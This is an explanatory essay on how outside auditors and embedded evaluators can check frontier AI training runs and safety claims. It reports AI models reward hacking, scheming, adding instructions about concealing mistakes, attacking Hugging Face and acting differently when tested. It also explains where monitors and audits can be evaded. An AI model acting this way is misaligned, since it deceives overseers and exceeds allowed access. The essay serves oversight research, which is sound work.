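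The auditor would still have to decide whether the reasons were good enough, which requires some idea of how much risk the public should bear. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. Without such a limit, an adequacy auditor has to choose between the developer's view of acceptable risk and their own.

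## What an outsider can establish about a training process

An auditor with a good standard still needs facts to compare with it. The argument's sixth premise is that an outsider can establish the relevant facts about training. Outsiders usually see a model only after its training is over, so they have to rely on the model, the developer's records and the memories of the developer's staff.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

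Different training processes can produce models that do equally well on a given test, so an outsider can't tell from a good result which process the developer used.

Suppose a developer says it removed papers on virus engineering from its training data. An outsider might test this by asking the model to complete sentences from one of those papers. If the model can, it may have trained on the paper or only on a review that quotes it. A model that fails may still have trained on the paper without retaining the wording. According to research cited in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), this kind of test, called *membership inference*, can neither reliably confirm nor refute that a particular record was in the training data, especially for large models.

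Tests can also miss the effects of bad rewards. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including malformed tasks that encouraged cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model cheated often on hacking and benchmark tasks, but did no worse than the regular model on safety tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. An outsider who ran only those safety tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the training.

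The timing of tests matters too. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a dangerous tendency could appear partway through training and become undetectable by the end, though Apollo is very uncertain about this. Apollo also points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before final testing, and warns that models may behave differently during tests.

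### Five claims about training

An auditor may need to check at least five claims:

- *Which data the developer used.* This includes whether it filtered out dangerous material and kept test questions out of the training data.
- *What it rewarded.* A faulty grader can reward a model for appearing to finish a task, and the developer may not notice.
- *Whether graders saw the model's written reasoning.* Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If the grader that sets the reward reads it too, training may teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts, and monitoring becomes less useful.
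- *Whether the tested checkpoint is the deployed one.* Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and advised against deploying it. In one test setting, the version Anthropic released schemed half as often. In another there was no significant change.
- *Whether the developer disclosed every run.* A developer could show an auditor its well-behaved training runs and leave out the others.

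The claim that a developer has disclosed all its training runs is the hardest to check, because a good record can establish that a run took place but not that there were no others.

### Signed statements and interviews

The easiest evidence to obtain is an *attestation*, a signed statement for which the signer can be held responsible. A manager might attest, for example, that no grader had access to the model's reasoning. The signature proves only that the manager was willing to take responsibility for the statement, but this is some evidence that the statement is true if a false one could end the manager's career or lead to a lawsuit.

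Outside assessments already rely on developers' statements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post on the evaluation. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the developers likewise supplied non-public information and approved what METR could disclose.

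A manager could sign the statement in good faith and still be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that graders had accidentally had access to models' reasoning, so a statement signed before these discoveries would have been false.

A developer's refusal to attest to a claim can be informative. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, according to the terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

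Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as why a team abandoned a run. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help assessors find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But employees may misremember, or stay quiet to protect their jobs. A hospital surveyor can question whichever nurse is on duty, whereas OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo interviews. When a developer chooses the interviewees, the people who know about a problem may not be among them.

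Von Arx also pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. Old messages would be useful because employees did not write them with an auditor in mind.

### Logs, code and records of decisions

Training logs and code are usually better evidence than answers a developer prepares for an auditor, because the developer created them for its own use. Code can nearly settle whether graders saw the model's reasoning, because it specifies which parts of the output the training software sent them. The auditor must still confirm that this version of the code trained the released model and that nobody has altered the logs.

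The amount of material is a serious practical problem, because even complete records are of limited use to an auditor who can't search them reliably. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident.

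Logs also tend to record what happened but not why. Apollo Research therefore proposes *process reviews*, in which the developer documents each intervention in a run, including what staff noticed and how they responded. For example, if a model starts to exploit a faulty grader, staff could fix the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint. They could also let the run continue and add examples of good behaviour, which might hide the tendency without removing it.

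Interventions that are sensible individually can cause a problem together. If staff respond to alarming reasoning often enough by training the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, the effect may be much the same as rewarding such reasoning directly. An auditor with the full record could count these interventions, but Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how many are too many, and the developer writing the record has an incentive to play them down.

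### Checkpoints and training data

Auditors can make their own observations if they have access to checkpoints. In the simplest arrangement, the auditor sends the developer a fixed set of tests, which the developer runs on its checkpoints before returning the results. Apollo Research thinks developers should try this right away. Direct access is better, because the auditor can follow up on a strange answer and doesn't have to trust the developer to run the tests properly. Either way, testing a series of checkpoints could reveal a tendency that peaks halfway through training.

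An auditor can also check whether the tested model is the deployed one by comparing *hashes*, which are short strings computed from each model's file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash, so if the hashes match, the files contain the same model. The auditor has to take the deployed model's hash from the servers that answer customers' requests, because a dishonest developer could otherwise supply the tested file twice. A match doesn't verify the filters around the model.

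Checkpoint tests show what a model does on the evaluator's tasks, but not what its training rewarded. To find that out, an auditor has to inspect the training data. In reinforcement learning, this data includes *environments* (the tasks and the software that scores them) and *rollouts* (records of the model's attempts). A rollout in which the model cheated and received a high reward is strong evidence that training encouraged cheating.

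Training data can also help explain a failure. Developers can easily remove a single bad dataset, but a pressure from hundreds of training environments is much harder to correct. Apollo worries that developers' own staff have an incentive to conclude that a failure has a simple cause.

Developers have good reasons to limit this access. Competitors could use training data if they obtained it in bulk, but evaluators can work on the developer's own machines, with limits on what they can copy. Algorithms are harder to protect, because a few sentences can describe a valuable one, and an evaluator who has read them will remember them.

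Apollo suggests starting with a small slice of the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently, or with an outdated run. Alternatively, the evaluator could write instructions for an AI grader, and the developer would apply them to its own data and return only the scores. These compromises all weaken the evidence. A small slice reveals little about the rest of the run, and an old run may not resemble the current one. An evaluator who receives only scores has to trust that the developer produced them honestly.

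Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting them. But it rightly points out that evaluators can do this work while training continues, so it need not delay a release the way tests of the final model do.

### Repeating part of a run

An auditor can check a training log by repeating some of the training. The best-known version of this idea is *Proof-of-Learning*, which *SciCheck* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026) describe. It works as follows:

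1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records the data it used between them.
2. The verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and trains it on the recorded data.
4. The verifier compares the result with the next checkpoint that the developer saved.

Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier may have to accept a close match. A match is good evidence that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next, which an interview cannot establish. But repeating even a small part of the training takes a lot of compute. If a run used 10,000 chips for 90 days, repeating 1% of it would take 9,000 chip-days.

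*SciCheck* reports that researchers have shown an adversary can construct logs that pass the check using fewer resources than honest training requires. *OVIG* adds that many such checks compare the end points using only a single measure of distance, which may allow undeclared changes in between.

One defence is to make the developer commit to its data and checkpoints in advance, for example by giving the auditor their hashes before anyone knows which intervals the auditor will choose. The developer then can't replace the data or checkpoints without changing the hashes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes this approach because outsiders can establish little after training. An auditor therefore needs to be involved before training begins.

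### Cryptographic and statistical proofs

In a *zero-knowledge proof of training*, the developer proves that it followed a stated procedure without revealing the data or the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a two-stage design called ZkAudit. First, the developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that the weights resulted from training on those data. Later, an auditor can request answers to questions about the committed material, such as whether the data contained a particular document, without seeing the material itself.

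Such proofs are far too slow for frontier models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a 2025 system that takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If it took a full second and the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need more than a day per update, and a training run contains many thousands of updates. In June 2026, *OVIG* also described these systems as still costly and hard to use at scale.

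Statistical methods are cheaper. For a short time after training on a text, a language model predicts it unusually well, so a series of checkpoints reveals roughly the order in which the model received its data. If this order matches the developer's records, the records are more credible. However, Liu and Sharma report that these methods rarely detect data that the developer used but never declared.

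Liu and Sharma propose a method called Witnesses, which records every update and repeats only a few. The developer first declares its starting weights and its update procedure *f*. An honest update then satisfies

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the training algorithm's working memory and *d* for the batch of data. At each update, the software does the following:

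1. It computes short fingerprints of the weights and working memory before and after the update, and a hash of the data.
2. It signs this record and links it to the previous one, so that anyone who changes an old record breaks the chain.
3. With probability *p*, it repeats the update and checks the result against *f*.

The software fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix *Q* and hashing the result. This takes little time because *Q* is narrow. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to only a few weights will almost certainly alter the fingerprint. Anyone who wants to cheat without altering the fingerprint therefore has to change many weights, which makes the cheating easier to catch by repeating the update.

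If *k* updates broke the declared procedure and the software always recognised a bad update when it repeated one, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* at 1%, the software would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that cheated on 300 updates, but only a 1% chance of catching one that cheated on a single update.

Liu and Sharma tested Witnesses on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a run at the top of that range, Witnesses increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. That is less overhead than other proofs require, but a 19% increase would add about 17 days to a 90-day run, and few developers competing with each other would accept that delay voluntarily.

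The method also depends on the developer being unable to copy or tamper with the program that signs the records, even though the program runs on the developer's own machines. This assumption may be reasonable for the paper's main purpose, letting researchers compare results on a public leaderboard, but it is much less safe for a large company with skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake. The verifier also needs the final weights, and the training data too if it is to confirm that the developer left something out, so an auditor would still need inside access.

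Even a flawless proof would show only that the developer applied the declared procedure to the declared data. If that procedure rewarded cheating, the model could still learn to cheat.

### Measuring the computing hardware

A developer can leave a training run out of its records, but the run still uses chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. Its declared training runs used 5 million, and serving customers used another 3 million. An auditor can then ask what the company did with the remaining million. Financial auditors look for missing transactions similarly, by starting from bank statements instead of the company's own books.

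These measurements may be the best evidence that a list of runs is complete, but they show little about what happened in any of them. Small runs can go unnoticed in the unexplained remainder, and a company may have rented chips elsewhere. The auditor also needs meters that the developer cannot tamper with. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how developers allocate their computing power, but they include checks on the hardware itself only at AAL-4, which is not yet feasible.

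### What a sample of runs can reveal

An auditor who can't examine every run might inspect a random sample. Suppose a developer has carried out 200 runs and broke a rule in 4 of them, and the auditor inspects 20. The chance that the sample contains none of the 4 is

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65

so the chance of drawing at least one is about 35%. To raise it to 95%, the auditor would have to inspect 105 runs, more than half the total. At 35%, the penalty would have to be almost three times what the company gains by breaking the rule to deter it.

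Even the 35% figure generously assumes that the auditor has a complete register of runs and that violations are visible in the record. If the developer leaves the 4 bad runs out of the register, the auditor will find nothing even after inspecting all of the other 196. If the register is complete but the auditor has only a 50% chance of recognising the problem in a bad run, the chance of finding at least one violation falls to about 19%.

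The auditor can improve these odds by choosing runs more carefully, such as by starting with those that led to a released model. But a better sample doesn't help if the register is incomplete. In 2026 a well-equipped auditor can establish a good deal about a run that the developer discloses, but very little about whether the developer disclosed every run.

### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A specific claim helps the evaluator decide which records to request, and the developer can't support it with general assurances. But an evaluator may overlook a danger that no claim covers.

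Apollo Research is trying this approach at OpenAI in a pilot announced in November 2026. The pilot concerns *subversion*, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes as models undermining the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned with their developer's intentions and under its control. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will have access to relevant code and datasets, and to rollouts with their rewards and any available reasoning. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, also lists records of training interventions and of behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitoring systems.

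The wording of the four claims suggests what could refute each of them.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Datasets, code, rollouts and rewards | Rollouts in which the model undermined a safeguard and earned a high reward |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Apollo's own tests of models and checkpoints | A strong test in which a model attempts subversion |
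| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | One confirmed attempt by a model in internal use |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Written reasoning, monitoring systems and intervention records | A known case of subversion whose reasoning the monitors missed |

These claims are much easier to refute than to prove. A single attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use, but a year of clean records would not prove it, since the monitors might have missed an attempt. That claim therefore depends on the one about detectable reasoning, because a lack of warnings means little if monitors can't recognise the reasoning behind subversion.

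The claim about training incentives needs more judgement, because a few accidental rewards among millions of rollouts might not amount to an incentive, and Apollo and OpenAI could disagree about how many would. A weak set of tests could make the claim about evaluations look true.

UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so even a positive finding would not apply to OpenAI's other models.

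### Errors that developers found and disclosed

OpenAI has a policy against grading models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. A new automated system found that graders had nevertheless received it in some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis and notes that Anthropic made the same kind of mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

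Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning could cause developers to overlook misbehaviour, or to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers train them on this reasoning. Redwood points out that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading models' reasoning. Redwood does not consider these incidents representative of how well Anthropic carries out its safety work.

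In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed another problem from its training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly added instructions for its future versions about concealing mistakes. The Russian-language site Astera gives a less alarming account. It reports that a research model added stray instructions to working summaries in 27 cases, that these came from a separate run OpenAI did not use for the final model, and that OpenAI later fixed a technical error in how the summaries were produced. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts how serious the problem was, but an auditor with the rollouts could. However, if OpenAI had listed only the runs that led to a released model, the auditor would not have known to ask for this one.

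These disclosures show that developers sometimes publish embarrassing findings without being forced to. They also show that people with full access can easily miss a violation. OpenAI's staff had the code and logs, yet the grading error affected several released models before anyone noticed. An auditor who read a random sample of the same logs might well have missed it too. OpenAI found it with a tool that could look for one specific error, which suggests that auditors should be able to run their own automated searches across every run, as well as read a sample.

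Developers could also use these errors to test auditors. They could give an auditor the records of several old runs, including one with a known error, without revealing which run had the error or what went wrong. If the auditor missed it, their clean report on a new model would deserve less trust.

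## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside the developer, with access close to that of an employee. Inside access helps because training records stay on the developer's systems and can take weeks to search. What the public learns depends on the terms of the arrangement, such as which records the evaluator can open, which staff will answer questions and who approves the report. People have checked banks and aircraft makers from the inside for decades, under very different terms.

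### Bank examiners and aircraft designees

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator, has long stationed its own examiners at the largest American banks. A bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Most of what they write stays confidential, but the OCC doesn't need publicity to get results, because it can order a bank to change a practice or fine it.

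Examiners inside a bank can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades made in London, while the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by a Senate subcommittee, found that the bank had withheld information about the trades. The OCC had also failed to follow up on the bank's reports that traders had exceeded their risk limits.

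Examiners can also grow too close to the people they examine. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. Staff told him that examiners deferred to the banks, and one reported seeing this within three weeks of starting the job.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees, called *designees*, approve much of the design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint designees individually, but a 2005 rule allowed it to authorise a company to select and manage them. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

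Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The House transportation committee's 2020 report described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing designees knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

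A panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was still appropriate and effective. Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 required the FAA to approve individual designees and banned companies from interfering with their work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reformed system still left room for retaliation through pay.

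Like bank examiners, embedded AI evaluators don't work for the company they evaluate. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares them to resident bank inspectors. But the company chooses them, as Boeing chose its designees. They also lack the legal authority of either group, since they cannot demand documents and the company doesn't need their approval to release a model.

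### How outside review moved inside

Outside evaluators used to work mostly on models about to be released, on terms set by the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which let evaluators publish research only after OpenAI had approved it in writing and treated anything an unreleased model produced as confidential. An evaluator who found that such a model behaved dangerously would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and says no payment depends on the results.

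Anthropic invited a different kind of review, in which METR examined the company's reasoning about risk. The first review covered a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2025). The evidence included capability tests, the behaviour of released models and experiments on *model organisms*, which are models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw to study it. METR later received an unredacted copy of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and published an account of how its two reviews differed.

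In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

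This is some evidence for premise 3, because METR criticised a company it depends on for access. But METR could find these flaws by reading an argument Anthropic had given it. It would have been much harder to discover something Anthropic had left out.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's 37-page report covered what came before and after, so the public had to rely mainly on the company for an account of its response.

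In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice because they noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express.

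OpenAI removed non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers said that none of it was important to their conclusions, except where they had marked otherwise. They also disclosed that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They worried that a harsher process might deter developers from inviting evaluators after the next serious incident, and this influenced what they wrote and redacted. They still stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

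In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. The board can compel an airline to produce evidence, so it has less reason to worry about being invited back.

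On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. One was a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It does not specify how the reviews should work, so the companies and their evaluators had to decide that themselves.

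### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

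Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which adds access like an employee's and has publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

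SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, each with a separate task. In the table, *alignment* refers to whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

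| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second study, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
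| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, through analysis of what happens inside the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to audit. Its main task is to help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, though it will also publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks it looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work counts as a first-party check if OpenAI directs it.

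### Access, and Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators by promising that OpenAI would do the same. Mother Jones and several former OpenAI staff understood this to mean access like an employee's, and whether Altman has kept his promise depends on whether that reading is correct.

OpenAI says its assessors can use "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, checkpoints and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor's access depends on its task. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. In many cases, OpenAI also gets to approve members of the research teams.

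Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but concludes that they fall well short of the pledge. They are brief pilots, with no access to Slack and limits on whom the assessors can talk to. He also notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In audit terms, OpenAI has commissioned evaluations and reviews of its methods but no compliance audit. METR's task at Anthropic, by contrast, includes the company's practices.

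In October, METR wrote that evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Within the chosen run, however, METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more.

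OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase and says they support its commitments under the Accord. That claim is fair, because the Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator. Altman's pledge went further, and OpenAI had not fulfilled it by November. Longer projects with wider access could still fulfill it, and Transluce plans a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027.

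Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to the access an employee has, but the limit on model architecture could matter. Although much of METR's work probably doesn't depend on the architecture, an evaluator would want to know if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because monitors would have less to read.

### Whether six people are enough

Apollo and METR each have six people working inside one developer. Apollo's team will have roughly 500 person-days over four months. The three Hugging Face investigators spent six days on site, or at most 18 person-days, examining a single week of events. Apollo has far more time, but it must also examine training incentives, tests, internal use and monitoring.

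The experience of banks suggests that adding evaluators would help less than hoped. At JPMorgan, 65 examiners did not prevent the loss, partly because they did not follow up on warnings they had received. A small team with good search tools and a narrow question may learn more than a large team that reads whatever the company sends.

Small teams have already found weaknesses that developers' staff had missed. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in 2026 that tested the systems companies use to monitor AI agents working internally. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems and also found new vulnerabilities. But teams this small cannot establish that a whole company has no other weaknesses.

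METR has warned against treating its work as an assurance of safety. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and that nobody should treat them as audits. METR's predecessor said it would need to test the final version of GPT-4 and train the model further itself before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. METR also says it will describe the limits of its access in its reports on Anthropic.

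METR's size also limits how many companies could have such a team. If all six signatories of the Accord wanted six people from METR, METR would need 36, about as many as its whole staff in mid-2026. Developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make it even harder for METR to staff every team.

### Talking to staff, and the dismissals at OpenAI

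Employees can tell an evaluator which records matter and which official explanations their colleagues doubt. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if the company attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if an engineer says that managers ignored a warning about a training run, and OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo has to find the warning in the records it can see. The warning may be in a Slack message that Apollo cannot read. Without that proof, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

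Employees must also feel safe to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

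Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In an 8 October letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

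Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and someone helping an investigation can still disclose more than company policy allows. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, which counts against that fear, although the agreement was narrower than METR wanted.

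Whichever account is correct, many employees will say as little as possible to evaluators if they don't know what they may share and have seen colleagues lose their jobs over disclosures. Boeing's designees had a similar problem, since their employer controlled their careers. A written rule on what employees may disclose to evaluators, with protection for those who follow it, would help both sides. In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter by evaluators asking for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings.

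### Who controls the report

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. OpenAI's principles also called for both sides to agree on scope and access before testing, and for assessors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Developers would keep the right to protect sensitive information.

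As late as 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, the developer's employees would watch embedded teams as they worked, which would protect secrets but make candid interviews almost impossible.

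Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while establishing a working relationship with them. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Neither reply rules out what Reuters reported. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources.

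The terms announced since then give METR considerable freedom at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Anthropic can also redact only narrow categories of information, which makes it harder to use redactions to hide an embarrassing result.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it some of the same protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo found that training had rewarded models for undermining a safeguard, and the examples were removed at OpenAI's request, readers would see the conclusion without the evidence. Apollo could tell readers how much the redaction mattered, but they would have to trust its judgement.

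Transluce faces a stricter limit because it cannot publicly share results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about.

Anthropic's tiers give SecureBio a reason not to upset the company, which can block its report and would decide whether to move it up a tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, which makes sense if SecureBio first has to show that it can keep secrets. Publishing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up would reduce the pressure on SecureBio. SecureBio says it follows its own published principles, which build on the evaluators' AEF-1 standard, but these cannot give it publication rights that its agreement withholds.

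The developers' concern about secrets has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a team with access to several developers' secrets would be a tempting target. Better security at evaluators would address this concern without giving developers any control over the evaluators' conclusions.

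### Influence on decisions

The announced terms of both arrangements give evaluators no power to delay a release or stop a training run. Evaluators' influence depends on persuading staff while they are inside the company and on how the public responds to their reports.

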